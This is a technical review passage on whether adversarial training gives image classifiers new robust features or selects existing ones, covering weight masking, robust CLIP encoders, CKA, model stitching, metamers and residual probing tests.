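Allen-Zhu and Li prove, for their own synthetic data, that the tangent kernel of their two-layer network cannot withstand perturbations of a size that the adversarially trained network can, whatever algorithm fits the kernel. The proof therefore covers every possible reweighting of the kernel's features, as well as linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials.

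These two results are good evidence that robustness requires learned features, but they don't show whether standard training learns them, because the kernel's features come from an untrained network. The kernel cannot learn features, so it fails even on Allen-Zhu and Li's data, where standard training learns the robust features in nearly pure form.

A small experiment in the supplement comes closer to the question. Tsilivis and Kempe adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 25 or 50 epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation and continued adversarial training. The approximation could only reweight the features the network had when they switched. Accuracy stagnated compared with ordinary adversarial training, and the earlier they switched, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Switching after standard training instead would directly test whether a standard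 network's features are enough for robustness.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked how the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network changed during training. Under adversarial training, the kernel moved further from its starting point than under standard training, stabilized sooner, and had a larger share of its eigenvalue total in the 20 largest eigenvalues. They infer that adversarial training both learns new robust features and gives the robust ones more weight. The claim about weight is well supported if the features with the largest eigenvalues remain the robust ones. There is less support for the claim that adversarial training learns new features, because the kernel's movement shows that its features changed from the start of training, but doesn't show that they differ from those standard training would have learned.

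### Deleting weights from a standard network

Engineers often delete weights from trained networks to make them smaller. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, developed a way to do this for robust networks, and then applied it to a standard network to see whether a robust one was hidden inside. Their method leaves the values of the weights θ alone and searches for a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that determines which weights to keep:

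$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta \odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

N is the number of weights, and ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask. Gradient descent cannot optimize a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the method gives each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight. At each step, the network classifies attacked images using only the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent then updates all the scores, so a deleted weight can come back. For CIFAR-10, the search takes 20 epochs.

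Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 that had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 after standard training. Deleting half of its weights, without changing the others, raised its robust accuracy to 43.5%. This is 84% of the 51.9% that an adversarially trained VGG-16 reached.

Sehwag and colleagues also did the opposite search, deleting half of the adversarially trained VGG-16's weights to maximise clean accuracy. This raised its clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%, almost as high as the standard network's.

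Some details make the 43.5% less certain. It was measured with a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, which is reasonably strong, but the masked standard network was not tested with AutoAttack, which lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 51.9% to 48.3%. Sehwag and colleagues do not give the robust subnetwork's clean accuracy. Their adversarial training also used 500,000 extra images, and if the mask search used them too, the mask may contain information that was not available to the standard network.

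Half of the weights in a standard network seem to form a fairly robust network, and the other half seem to make it less robust. Selection could explain these results, but they would also follow if choosing the mask could create features that the original network did not have.

### Masks in untrained networks

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, ran much the same search on networks with random weights. The search lasted 160 epochs, with seven-step PGD attacks at each step. An untrained network has not learned any features, so if a mask makes it robust, the mask must have created the features.

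An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 50.19% robust accuracy and 81.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. An untrained ResNet-18, masked to keep 20% of its weights, came within 2.08 points of that robust accuracy and 2.43 points of that clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, masked networks that kept between 5% and 70% of their weights were 0.6 to 4.2 points less robust than the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 2/255, a masked, untrained ResNet-101 reached 40.65% robust accuracy, compared with 37.09% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of about the same size as the masked network.

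Fu and colleagues also compared masks in untrained, standardly trained and adversarially trained networks. For the same number of remaining weights, masks in adversarially trained networks were the most robust. Masks in standardly trained networks were consistently less robust than masks in untrained ones, so standard training had made the weights a worse starting point for the search than random weights.

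This largely removes the VGG-16 result's apparent support for selection. If standard training had produced robust features that a mask could uncover, a standard network should have been easier to make robust than an untrained one. However, Fu and colleagues used the method of drawing random weights that worked best out of four, so part of the advantage may come from the distribution of the weights. The comparison shows that a successful mask is no evidence that standard networks have robust features, but they may still have them.

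### Choosing a mask is a form of training

A simple calculation shows how deletion can create a feature. Suppose a neuron has 4,608 inputs, as many neurons in VGG-16 do, and each of its weights is randomly +1 or −1. Suppose also that a useful robust feature is a weighted sum of the same inputs, with its own pattern of +1s and −1s. The cosine between the two weight vectors is typically about 0.015, so the neuron is almost unrelated to the feature.

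Now delete every weight whose sign disagrees with the feature. About half of the d weights remain, and all of them agree with it. The cosine becomes

$$\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d/2}\,\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The neuron now responds mainly to a feature it previously ignored, although the remaining weights are unchanged. A different mask could have aligned the same neuron equally well with almost any other pattern of signs.

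The search for a mask also works like training, because it attacks labelled images and follows the gradient of the loss. In VGG-16, the search decides whether to keep or remove each of 15.3 million weights, while refitting the last layer adjusts only 2,560 numbers. Fu and colleagues describe the search as a way of training the network's architecture instead of its weights.

This also explains why masks can make an untrained network robust but reweighting a kernel's features cannot. A mask changes what the neurons in every layer compute, whereas reweighting leaves the features fixed.

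### Removing whole channels

A mask that can only remove whole channels is a better test of selection. In a convolutional network, a channel is one filter's responses across the image, so it corresponds roughly to one feature. Removing the channel removes that feature and leaves the others in the same layer unchanged.

Fu and colleagues also tried coarser masks on their untrained networks. Masks that removed whole rows or kernels, which are small blocks of weights within a filter, still produced robust networks, though these lost more accuracy. Masks that removed whole channels produced no network with decent robustness. Fu and colleagues think this is because a large block of random weights is unlikely to form a meaningful, robust feature by chance.

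Removing channels from a network with random weights does little to make it robust, which gives the channel-level test a low baseline. If removing channels made a standard network robust, the likely explanation would therefore be that standard training had learned robust features.

The test also needs a realistic maximum for robust accuracy after pruning. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters from an adversarially trained VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0%, with a clean accuracy of 52.9%. Removing 90% of the filters left robust accuracy at 16.7%. Since pruning lowers robust accuracy this much even in a network with robust features, 30% would be a good result for a standard network that had lost half of its filters.

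Removing a channel also changes the input to every later layer, so a mask over the whole network could still alter features in the upper layers. A cleaner test would be to remove channels from one layer at a time and then refit only the readout.

If the standard network did no better than an untrained one, it might have no robust features, or it might have a fragile part in every channel, as the purification account predicts. Fitting an adversarial readout to all the channels could help distinguish these cases, because the readout can cancel fragile parts that removing channels would leave in place.

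### Retraining an encoder to keep its original features

If every feature has a fragile part, researchers may have to change all the weights to remove it. They can still require the network to compute the same features as before. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, so that an image lies close to a description of it. Their method, FARE, starts from the original image encoder φ_org and trains a copy φ to minimise

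$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\varphi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\varphi(z) - \varphi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

For each image, an attack searches for the altered version whose embedding under the new encoder is furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then reduces that distance. The method uses no labels or texts, so the original embeddings are the only target. If the loss is small, the new encoder gives both the clean image and its attacked version nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image.

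Any linear readout that worked on the original embeddings then becomes robust without refitting. If a readout scores two classes with weight vectors w_y and w_k, an attack can change the difference between the scores by at most the length of w_y − w_k times the square root of the loss. It cannot reverse the decision if the original difference was larger than that. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound for CLIP's own classifier, which compares images with texts by cosine similarity. If the new embedding differs from the original by 10% of its length, no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.2.

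They trained the encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They then put it into LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. They compared it with TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially trains CLIP to classify ImageNet without requiring it to preserve its embeddings. The table gives average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. These are not percentages, since captioning scores can exceed 100.

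| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 kept 93% of the original clean score, and the one trained at 4/255 kept 85%. Both were far more robust than the original. On VQAv2, a question-answering task, LLaVA's score under attack at 4/255 was 0.0 with the original encoder and 30.5 with the FARE encoder trained at that limit. Switching to that FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's clean score from 74.5 to 68.3.

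A standard encoder's final features are therefore enough for considerable robustness if the network can learn a more robust way to compute them. This is close to what the purification account predicts, since the two encoders nearly agree on clean images but differ sharply under attack. The loss in clean performance suggests that some of the original features are hard to make robust.

The comparison with TeCoA does not show whether new features help. TeCoA could learn them and usually did worse, but LLaVA's language model had been trained on the original embeddings, so it could not make good use of different ones. TeCoA's training also ignores the length of an embedding, which LLaVA uses. A fairer comparison would retrain the part of LLaVA that connects the encoder to the language model.

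Later methods may be less useful for this question, even if they make CLIP more robust. For example, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes using text to guide adversarial fine-tuning. Text can supply information that the original embeddings lack, so if such a method succeeded, it would be weaker evidence that the original features were enough.

FARE also constrains only the encoder's final output. All the earlier layers can change, and the encoder may need new intermediate features to compute the old embeddings robustly. Researchers could check this by trying to predict the new encoder's intermediate activations from the original encoder's.

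## Comparing the representations of standard and robust networks

Schlarmann and colleagues trained their robust encoder to copy the outputs of a standard one. Most robust networks are not trained to match a standard network. Two separately trained networks can hold the same information in different neurons, so comparing their weights with a measure such as θ reveals little. Researchers usually compare activations instead.

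Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways to compare representations. Geometric comparison runs the same images through both networks and measures how similarly their activations are arranged, for instance whether images that lie close together in one network also do so in the other. Functional comparison feeds the activations of one network into the other and checks whether the combination still works.

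A low score on either kind of test does not show that the robust network has new features. The geometry can differ because the two networks weight the same features differently. Substitution can fail because the map between the networks is too simple, or because fragile parts are mixed into features that both networks have.

### What linear CKA measures and ignores

The most common geometric measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Then

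$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA ignores the order of the neurons, and also any rotation, reflection, shift or uniform rescaling of the activations. It does not ignore a stretch along some directions only.

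That matters because directions with high variance count for much more than the others. The same formula can be written in terms of each layer's principal directions:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\rho_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of X and Y, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i of X and direction j of Y. Suppose each network has one direction with variance 100 and a hundred with variance 1. If the two networks share only the large direction, CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, even though a linear readout from the standard network would recover only one of the robust network's 101 features.

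Conversely, CKA can be low even when both networks have the same features. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1 in the standard network and 1 and 100 in the robust one, CKA is about 0.02, although a linear readout recovers each network's features perfectly from the other. Adversarial training could therefore produce a low score even if it only selected among existing features.

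Real networks show the same kind of mismatch. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the variance along a principal direction does not directly reflect how much information it carries for later layers, and that pairs of networks can differ in CKA even when one works well on the other's activations. Switching to another geometric measure does not easily solve the problem. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt write in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

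CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show whether the robust network's features contain the standard network's or the reverse. If the standard network has one feature and the robust network has that feature plus another of equal variance, CKA is 0.71. It is also 0.71 if the standard network has both features and the robust network has only one of them.

### Layer by layer in robust networks

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a network, and then layers across networks. The main CIFAR-10 models were wide residual networks. The standard one had 94.9% clean accuracy, and the one adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 had 86.4% clean accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy.

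In standard networks, CKA tends to show a block structure, in which groups of neighbouring layers resemble each other and differ from the rest. In the robust networks that Cianfarani and colleagues studied, this structure largely disappeared and even distant layers were similar, which they describe as a lack of specialisation. They found the same pattern with two other similarity measures and in seven networks from the RobustBench catalogue. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also reports greater similarity across layers after adversarial training, whichever learning scheme it used. However, a single strong direction that persists from layer to layer could produce much of this similarity.

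Comparing a standard network with a robust one addresses the question of new features more directly. CKA showed substantial differences between their representations throughout the network, on both clean and attacked images. As the two-feature example shows, these differences could come from new features or from a change in the variance of old ones.

In the standard network, the activations for clean images and their attacked versions were similar only in the first few layers, while in the robust network they stayed similar throughout. An attack on a standard network therefore seems to disrupt mostly the deeper layers, and a readout from the first layers may look robust simply because the attack has changed little by that point.

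Cianfarani and colleagues also varied the width of their networks. Robust networks of different widths had similar early layers but different late ones, while standard networks showed the opposite pattern. The late layers may be where adversarial training uses extra capacity to build new features, but they may also be where the network memorises its training data. Robust accuracy on the training images rose from 50.9% in the narrowest network to 98.9% in the widest, but on held-out images it rose only from 42.9% to 48.9%. The researchers found that overfitting during adversarial training mostly affects the deeper layers.

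### Do robust networks resemble one another?

If adversarial training reliably adds a feature, separately trained robust networks should share it. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust.

Another weakness of CKA is that it can rate networks as similar when they respond to different features. Dogs' ears and fur usually appear together in photographs, so a network that responds only to ears can have much the same activations as one that responds only to fur. Jones and colleagues therefore compared networks on rebuilt images meant to keep only what one network uses, made in much the same way as those of Ilyas and colleagues. On these images, different architectures were much less similar than earlier work had suggested, but their similarity increased with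 robustness.

CKA on rebuilt images can also show whether one network uses features that the other doesn't. If the images are rebuilt from the standard network, they should lack whatever only the robust network uses, and the two networks' activations should no longer match. Rebuilding from the robust network tests the reverse. Jones and colleagues found an asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks, and concluded that their representations are highly entangled. In a blog post about the work, *a better index of similarity*, Jones adds that making an architecture more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, however robust the other one was. That includes standard networks, so they probably share at least some of what robust networks converge on.

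*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison at the last layer before the output, using CKA and three other measures. Its ImageNet networks had ℓ2 limits from 0 to 3. On ImageNet photographs, the original trend held on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it held on only one, which measures how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours the two networks share. On rebuilt images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

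The networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less on average as robustness increased, and agreement was well below the maximum that their accuracies would allow. Some of this fall is expected because accuracy falls too: two networks that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, but at 60% accuracy they need to agree on only 20%. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

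Convergence among robust networks is compatible with addition, but it is not evidence for addition over selection, because networks that all kept the same few robust features and dropped the rest would also become similar.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching is the usual way to test whether one network can use another's activations. It joins the lower half of a front network f to the upper half of an end network g:

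1. The researcher freezes both networks and chooses a layer i in each.
2. The front network processes an image x up to layer i, giving the activations f≤i(x).
3. A small map T converts these into activations for the end network. In convolutional networks, T is usually an affine map between channels, the same at every position in the image.
4. The end network's remaining layers, g>i, turn the result into a prediction.
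5. The researcher trains only T, then measures the clean and robust accuracy of the combined network.

Such a map has 4,160 parameters after the first block of a ResNet-18 and 262,656 after the last, compared with about 11 million in the whole network.

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that standard networks with different starting weights usually stitch together with little loss of clean accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, extended the method to robust networks. In one version they trained the map on clean images. In the other they minimised

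$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,L\bigl(F(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\bigl(F(x+\delta),y\bigr)\right],\qquad F=g_{>i}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

where α is the share of attacked images, either one half or all of them. The attack passes through the whole stitched network.

The order of the networks matters in stitching. To test whether the robust network has features that the standard one lacks, the early layers should come from the standard network and the upper layers from the robust one. If the robust layers work as well on the standard network's activations as on the robust network's own, the standard network provides enough information for them to classify the images, but it may still lack some robust features.

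### Results by layer and direction

Balogh and Jelasity's main experiments used ResNet-18 networks with eight blocks on CIFAR-10. The standard network had 90.7% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The two robust networks had clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2%, and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1% at 8/255 under a slightly weakened form of AutoAttack.

| Front → end | Map trained on clean images | Map trained on attacked images, alone or mixed with clean ones |
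|---|---|---|
| Standard → robust | Clean accuracy survives at every block, but robust accuracy disappears after the first few | Some robust accuracy survives in the first few blocks, and none worth the name from the middle onwards |
| Robust → standard | Clean accuracy survives at every block, and robust accuracy survives in the last ones | The first half does not match well, but both accuracies survive in the last few blocks |
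| Robust → robust | Clean accuracy equals or exceeds that of the original networks, but robust accuracy disappears in the first half | Both accuracies survive throughout |

The clean-image results don't reliably show whether robust features match. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched a robust network to itself using a map trained on clean images, its clean accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell, although the features on both sides were identical. Training the map had shifted the balance between the two accuracies, much as refitting the last layer did for Carletti and colleagues.

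Training the map on attacked images is a fairer test, and two robust networks stitched together pass it. When the front network is standard, stitching fails from the middle layers onwards. If all the training images were attacked, the stitched network put most inputs in a single class, which is enough to get about 10% robust accuracy. If the training images were an even mix of clean and attacked, the stitched network stayed accurate on clean images but lost its robustness.

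At the last block, this is close to adversarially refitting only the final layer of a standard network, which is the strictest of the sufficiency tests. The failure is good evidence that no simple readout can extract a robust combination of the standard network's late activations. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the middle and late layers can no longer provide any robust features, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A more flexible map might succeed, and the failure could also be due to purification.

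The partial success in the first few blocks does not show much about standard training either. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski et al., 2023) found that stitching can sometimes succeed at shallow layers even when the front network is untrained, because the map can undo the little processing done by then. An untrained front network would therefore be a useful control for the robust experiments.

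In the opposite direction, the last few blocks of a standard network can replace those of a robust one. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to late layers grouping images by class, which makes the map between the networks easy to learn. To check, they stitched CIFAR-10 networks to networks trained on house numbers. The last layers were still interchangeable, even though the two datasets had no images or classes in common. So successful stitching near the output may only show that both networks sort their inputs into ten groups. Balogh and Jelasity place the largest difference between standard and robust networks in the middle layers, which go beyond simple processing but do not yet group the images clearly.

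They saw similar patterns with other architectures and datasets, though robustness survived better in some of them, including MNIST.

### When the map fools the end network

These experiments train the map on the classification task, a method called task loss matching. This method rewards any activations that lead the end network to the right answer, even activations the end network would never produce itself.

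Hernandez and colleagues stitched together 16 small residual networks in all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of one network to every block of the other. A layer in the front network stitched well to almost any proportionally earlier layer in the end network, though they had expected it to match one or two. They suspected that the stitching map was "hacking" the end network with unrealistic activations, but their numerical checks were inconclusive.

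Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this more systematically. They compared task loss matching with direct matching, which ignores the labels and makes the converted activations as close as possible to the end network's own:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\|\right]$$

A reasonable measure of similarity should rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself. Among the layers of a network trained from another seed, it should usually rate the corresponding layer as most similar. Balogh and Jelasity checked how often this happened in ten ResNet-18s and ten vision transformers, two types of image classifier.

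| Measure | Finds the same layer, ResNet-18 | Finds the same layer, transformer | Finds the corresponding layer, ResNet-18 | Finds the corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |

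Under task loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this happens mainly because the end network receives activations unlike any of its normal inputs.

This objection weakens the evidence from the successes in their earlier experiments more than the evidence from the failures. If a map that can use unrealistic activations still cannot make a standard front network robust, a map restricted to realistic ones is unlikely to do better.

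Direct matching comes closer to testing additionality, because it predicts the robust network's activations from the standard network's, and its error depends on which network is the target. It can therefore detect containment, but only the kind that an affine map can capture. It can also make two networks seem more different than they are, since it penalises errors in directions that the later layers barely use. Csiszárik and colleagues found layers where a stitched network lost its accuracy under direct matching but kept it high under task loss matching, even though the two original networks differed only in their starting weights.

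### Images that one network cannot tell apart

Model metamers are different images that produce the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. They can be used to test for a missing feature without fitting a readout. If two images produce the same activations at a layer of the standard network but different activations in the robust network, no readout from that layer of the standard network could recover the difference between them.

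In practice the match is only approximate. Suppose that a readout of the standard network's activations φ reproduces a robust feature r exactly, and that K is the readout's steepest slope. Then

$$|r(x')-r(x)| \le K\,\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|$$

If the activations for two inputs differ by 0.01 and the robust feature differs by 1, a readout that recovers the feature must have a slope of at least 100, so tiny changes in the activations will change its prediction a lot. Metamers like these therefore rule out every reasonably smooth readout, whereas an attack on one fitted readout shows only that this readout fails.

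Metamers made with the standard network and shown to the robust one can reveal information that only the robust network has. Testing for information that only the standard network has requires swapping the two networks.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, summarise the metamer experiments of Feather and colleagues as showing that standard networks develop idiosyncratic invariances, which adversarial training reduces. A network has such an invariance when it treats as identical some images that other networks distinguish. They attribute similar observations to Nanda and colleagues (2022), who measured how far two networks ignore the same differences in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*.

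The test images that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon rebuilt are also metamers. A robust network classified the ones rebuilt using a standard network with about chance accuracy, probably because it still responded to the starting image. The standard network's last layer therefore doesn't reliably determine what the robust network responds to in these images, although an earlier layer might.

This does not show that adversarial training built a new feature. In the earlier example, s is mostly r plus a small fragile part. An attacker can shift the fragile part until s takes the same value for two images with quite different values of r. The robust network represents these images differently, just as it would if r were entirely new. Metamers can therefore show that one representation fails to contain another, but not whether adversarial training added a new feature or purified an existing one.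 They are also unlike ordinary photographs, on which s might predict r almost perfectly.

### Stitching that takes account of what each network ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues combined metamers with stitching. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the front network's activations at the chosen layer nearly matched those for the original. They then trained the map to reproduce the end network's response to these metamers, and tested the stitched network on ordinary images. If both networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image, the end network responds to a metamer much as it would to the original, and the map learns the right correspondence. But if the end network responds to the metamers as it would to noise, the map learns from misleading targets and fails on the test images.

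The researchers first tested the method on two networks known to rely on different features. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from coloured pixels that the researchers had added to give away the class, and the other had learned from ordinary photographs. The networks' deep layers appeared highly similar under ordinary stitching, but the measured similarity fell to chance when the researchers used metamers.

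They then stitched two standard and two robust ResNet-18s in every combination of front and end, treating clean and attacked images separately. They scored each stitched network by how closely its class probabilities matched the end network's. With direct matching and a related method that also matches the later layers, ordinary stitching made standard and robust networks look compatible on both kinds of image. This need not contradict the failures Balogh and Jelasity found, because a stitched network can agree with the end network about an attacked image when both are wrong.

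Using metamers, the researchers found differences between standard and robust networks, and the most similar pair was consistently two robust networks. They found the same with other architectures and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check the method against.

For additionality, the useful combination is again a standard front network with a robust end network. This combination scored lower than two robust networks, but so did two standard networks from different seeds. Metamers made with one standard network may be unusual inputs for any other network, so the standard-to-robust score must be clearly below the score for two standard networks to be evidence that the robust network responds to features the standard one lacks.

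## Measuring what a robust representation adds to a standard one

Stitching can fail because of the map between the networks, or because the upper layers work only on activations of a particular kind. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the two representations directly. They can subtract from the robust representation everything that the standard one predicts and examine what is left, or they can give a readout both representations and measure how much its predictions improve over using the standard one alone.

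### Subtracting the predictable part

Let φ(x) be the standard network's activations for an image x, and ψ(x) the robust network's activations. The residual test has five steps:

1. The researcher runs both networks on a set of training images and records φ(x) and ψ(x).
2. A least-squares fit finds the matrix B and constant c that best predict ψ(x) from φ(x).
3. On held-out images, the researcher computes the remainder, e(x) = ψ(x) − Bφ(x) − c.
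4. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from the remainder on half of the held-out images. The other half gives its accuracy.
5. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with a second standard network in place of the robust one.

With linear readouts and squared error, a remainder that predicts the label always improves on the standard representation. If the label y is coded as a number, then, with unlimited data,

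$$R^2(y \mid \varphi, \psi) = R^2(y \mid \varphi) + R^2(y \mid e)$$

because the remainder is uncorrelated with φ.

The remainder's own accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each representation gives one score, normally distributed within each class with equal spread. If the standard score is 95% accurate and the remainder is only 60% accurate, their R² values are 0.73 and 0.06. Combined, they have an R² of 0.79, which corresponds to an accuracy of 97.4%. The remainder predicts the class poorly by itself, but it helps to cancel the standard score's errors.

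The fifth step matters because a remainder can also predict labels when the robust network has no new feature. For example, two standard networks might each compute how dog-like an image is, with different errors. Both scores together would predict the label better than one alone, so the second network's remainder would predict the label too.

The remainder also includes anything the robust network computes non-linearly from features that both networks have. For example, if s is a standard feature distributed symmetrically around zero and the robust network computes s², no linear readout of s predicts s², so all of it ends up in the remainder.

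An imperfect fit causes a less obvious error. Researchers often penalize large weights when they fit a readout. Suppose the robust feature is an exact copy of a standard one, and the penalty shrinks the fitted weight from 1 to 0.99. Subtracting the prediction then leaves 1% of the feature, which a classifier can multiply by 100 to recover the whole feature. Researchers can catch this error by predicting the standard network's activations from themselves with the same penalty and checking that the remainder does not predict labels.

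### What linear erasure removes

Methods for concept erasure remove information about a chosen concept from a representation while changing the rest as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of this kind, least-squares concept erasure, and includes a result that applies directly to the residual test. Among all the ways of changing ψ so that it has zero covariance with φ, the one that changes it least is

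$$\psi'(x) = \psi(x) - \Sigma_{\psi\varphi}\,\Sigma_{\varphi\varphi}^{+}\,\bigl(\varphi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\varphi]\bigr)$$

where Σ_ψφ holds the covariances between the two sets of activations, Σ_φφ holds those within the standard set, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Apart from a constant, ψ′ is the remainder from a least-squares fit. Subtraction therefore discards no more of the robust representation than it must.

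This version, which the paper calls Oracle LEACE, needs the value of φ for every image, and the researcher can get it by running the standard network. Ordinary LEACE would be the wrong tool because it can erase what the robust network adds. Once fitted, it applies a fixed transformation to ψ without using φ. Suppose that each representation is a single number and that their correlation is 0.5. Oracle LEACE leaves 75% of the robust feature's variance, but ordinary LEACE has to turn the feature into a constant, because any rescaled copy would still correlate with φ. With two large representations, ordinary LEACE could easily erase everything, whether or not the robust network had anything new.

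Ordinary LEACE suits concepts with few values. Erasing ten class labels removes at most nine directions, and erasing a yes-or-no concept removes at most one. A researcher could test whether a robust network uses a particular feature by erasing it with LEACE and measuring the drop in robust accuracy. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information from the language model BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although linear readouts recover that information best from earlier layers. How easily a readout recovers a feature is therefore a weak guide to where the network depends on it.

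Linear erasure does not remove non-linear information, and its guarantee depends on how one scores the readout. For a concept with discrete values, LEACE makes the average representation the same for every value, so no linear readout beats a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other. For example, suppose the score is always 0 in group A, while in group B it is +1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but if they are equally large, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly.

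### The remainder under attack

The remainder contains the standard network's activations with a minus sign. An attacker can therefore change the remainder by changing those activations, even if the robust feature barely changes.

The earlier features s and r nearly agree on clean images, but an attack can shift s by 3 and r by 0.2. If high values of both indicate a dog, and an attacker raises both by these amounts on pictures of dogs, the remainder falls by 2.74, nearly fourteen standard deviations, so a classifier fitted to the clean remainder fails. The researcher might conclude that whatever adversarial training added is fragile, although r has barely moved.

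The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the attack targets the standard network and lowers s by 3 on pictures of dogs and raises it by 3 on all other pictures. The remainder then rises by 2.74 for dogs and falls by 2.74 for other images. A classifier trained on these remainders would be almost perfect, but only because the direction of the attack on the standard network depends on the label.

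As a diagnostic, the researcher can compute the prediction from the clean image and subtract it from the robust network's activations for the attacked one. In the example, this remainder moves by only 0.2, which is small compared with the whole feature. But 0.2 is a full standard deviation of the remainder, the part of the feature that the standard network fails to predict, so the remainder may still look fragile. The movement is therefore worth reporting on both scales.

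### Giving a readout both representations

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method that avoids the subtraction. Applied to this question, it trains one readout on both representations and another on the standard one alone, and then compares their performance:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([\varphi;\psi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([\varphi;0])$$

The brackets mean joining two vectors end to end. In the second readout, zeros replace the robust representation.

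The more common approach trains separate readouts on φ and ψ and subtracts one score from the other. This can hide new features in a robust network, because robust networks usually classify clean images less accurately. If the readout reaches 95% accuracy on the standard representation and 87% on the robust one, the difference is −8 points, even if the robust representation contains something the standard one lacks. Information that the robust network has lost does not lower the conditional gain.

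Hewitt and colleagues relate the gain to how much uncertainty about the label a limited family of readouts V can remove. If f is a readout that assigns a probability to each label, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[R](Y)\bigr]$$

for a representation R. When cross-entropy is the measure of performance, the gain estimates H_V(Y | φ) − H_V(Y | φ, ψ). As with additionality, an unrestricted V could make the gain zero for any robust network.

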